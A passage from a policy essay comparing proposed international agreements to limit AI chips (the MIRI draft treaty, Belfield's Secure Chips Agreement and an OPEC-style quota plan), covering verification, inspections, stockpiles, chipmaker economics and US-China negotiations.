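They also admit that cheating with small clusters would be hard to catch. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, they say, but may miss sites with 1,000 and would struggle below 100. By their assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 H100s, worth roughly $31 million, would take about 12 days. This is less alarming because they set the ceiling below the level they consider dangerous, and the same cluster would need about 15 months to match the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1. But a government would need only a few such sites, or one site and better algorithms, to get well past the ceiling.

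The draft lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the whole Executive Council must consent, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting such an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's own spies and satellites, and on informants who would be offered asylum by members. These sources would give the two powers better evidence than BIS has now, but it would be less independent than the air samples from Jeju.

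Chipmakers would dislike the MIRI draft even more than the present controls. Nvidia can charge high prices because it releases faster chips every year or two, and the draft restricts the research behind them. Production quotas might suit the company better. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $27,000, so a million chips earn $22 billion above production costs. If a quota cut sales to 800,000 and the shortage pushed the price to $35,000, the company would earn $24 billion. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the oil cartel OPEC as a model for coordinating output, and cartels attract members because limiting output can raise profits in this way. Customers would pay the higher prices, so cloud companies would probably take over the lobbying against the quotas.

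None of the designs gives users a substitute comparable to what HFC-134a was for carmakers. The MIRI draft comes closest, because it would let hospitals, drug companies and makers of self-driving cars keep developing specialised systems and let everyone keep using today's chatbots. But companies want better general models than they have now, and the draft is designed to prevent those.

Only the MIRI draft deals properly with the stock of existing chips. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date in a few years or even months. That is a reasonable point about commercial competition but a weaker one about safety, because better algorithms let old chips do more.

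### Member or approved customer?

The Secure Chips Agreement would still deny chips to outsiders. The Montreal Protocol also cut off trade with outsiders, so this alone does not make the agreement a list of approved customers. The agreement differs from such a list in the limits sellers accept and in who judges the buyers.

When BIS allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy advanced chips, American officials set the conditions, and the United States accepted no matching obligations. Under Belfield's plan, American developers would have to meet the same standards as Emirati ones, and an international agency would check both. A state that was refused chips could see what it had to change. In these respects, joining the plan would be more like joining the Montreal Protocol, which let members trade with non-members that could prove they followed its rules.

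Membership in the Secure Chips Agreement would also be closer to being a customer because the United States could keep adding chips without limit, and its companies already have most of them. Members of the ozone treaty all eventually gave up the same chemicals. Belfield acknowledges that critics may call the arrangement unfair for the same reasons they criticise the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only some states to have a dangerous capability. He expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent any loss of access.

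Whether the plan amounts to a treaty depends on China's position. Belfield defends the plan as less hostile than the present controls, because China could regain access by proving that it met the standards. But he thinks the agency that certifies compliance will more likely consist of American allies, without China. If China can't join the agency, it has no way to be certified, and the agreement becomes a stricter version of the existing controls that treats other countries better. If China could join and American data centres accepted the same audits, most states would have good reason to treat the agreement as a treaty.

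### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed on much less than any of these designs requires. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. In November there were reports from Shenzhen of "minimum guardrails" for AI. The dialogue and hotline do not limit chips, and guardrails would presumably cover how companies build and use AI systems rather than how much hardware they own. The two countries' best-known earlier agreement on AI did not limit chips either. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

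Chips came up that autumn mainly in complaints about the American rule on renting. China's published objections to the rule did not propose a limit for both countries.

Even so, the September agreement is a plausible first step. Scher and colleagues expect countries to build up to their treaty gradually, starting with openness and trust-building measures, as arms control agreements usually have. They list steps governments could take immediately, including a hotline between American and Chinese officials. They also suggest that countries with large AI industries tell each other where their big data centres are. That would be the first step to involve chips directly, and it would reveal little that is secret, because the largest sites are already visible by satellite.

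### Whether the present controls help or hinder

The controls preserve the narrow supply chain that all three proposals rely on. Belfield points out that many stages of the chain have one to three companies, while each sensitive good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. If China had been able to buy EUV machines freely since 2019, inspectors would now have a larger number of advanced factories to watch.

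BIS already requires foundries and data centres to identify their customers, and the international registry that a common limit would need could start from their records. Washington could also offer China access to better chips as a reason to join. The MIRI draft presumes approval for chip sales between members, so China could buy Nvidia's best products if it accepted the limits and the inspectors.

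The damage to trust is harder to measure, but some of it already affects the tools for limiting chips. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20, and they would be at least as suspicious of a chip that stops working when a foreign licence expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the part that enforces the limit, so that every government can examine it. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, which would at least put both at the same risk. They cite an estimate that developing hardware that could resist a capable state would take two to five years.

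The MIRI draft would require China to declare any cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days. Chinese companies that obtained Nvidia chips illegally have had good reason to hide them, and would probably stay silent unless Washington first promised not to use the declarations against them or their suppliers.

Belfield's registry of six companies would miss Chinese-made accelerators, as would quotas set only by the producers that Al Ramiah and colleagues name. An agreement without China would therefore weaken as Huawei ships more chips. An agreement that included China would be less affected, because Huawei depends on a few factories that inspectors could monitor as easily as TSMC's. China's growing output might even make Washington more willing to negotiate, since denying China chips achieves less as Huawei sells more. India and China had similar leverage over the ozone treaty.

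The freeze on chipmaking may be the hardest part of such a negotiation. The MIRI draft restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, and requires the Executive Council's consent for every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members. China could therefore stop ASML from sending machines to TSMC, and the United States could stop it from sending them to SMIC. Though the rule applies equally to both sides, it would leave TSMC several generations ahead for as long as the treaty lasted. China would probably ask for EUV machines before it signed, and the United States has long worked to keep them out of China.
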